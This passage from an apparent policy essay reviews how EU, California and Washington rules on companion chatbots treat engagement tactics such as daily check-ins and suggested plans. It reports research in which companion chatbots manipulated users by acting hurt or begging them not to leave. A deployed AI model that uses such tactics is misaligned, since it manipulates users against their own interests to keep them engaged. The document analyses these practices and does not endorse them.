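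The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, not yet law, to deal with manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. A rule on addictive design could conceivably apply to a daily check-in meant to bring people back, depending on the rule's final wording and whether it covers assistants.

California's companion-chatbot law took effect in January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over time, and it exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a user might think it is human, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators who know that a user is a minor must also remind that user to take breaks. An earlier draft would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards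 and against encouraging people to use a chatbot more. Legislators removed that requirement, which was the part most relevant to teasers and check-ins.

Other states have since targeted engagement tactics directly. Washington passed a law in 2026, due to take effect in 2027, that bars companion chatbots from using manipulative engagement techniques on minors, such as acting hurt when a child tries to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found similar tactics in companion apps, where a chatbot begged or grabbed the user's arm. The law wouldn't help an adult whose assistant had politely suggested a course.

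A polite, useful-looking suggestion therefore falls outside nearly all of these laws, though ordinary consumer law may apply if it hides a payment or misstates a fact. There are good reasons not to extend them, since a law broad enough to cover the twelve-week plan would probably also cover careers advisers, keen friends and most self-help books. The proposal to make conversational agents fiduciaries is narrower, because it depends on whose interest the advice serves. Under such a duty, the woman could ask why she got the plan, and the fact that people who get plans come back would not be a good reason for giving her one.
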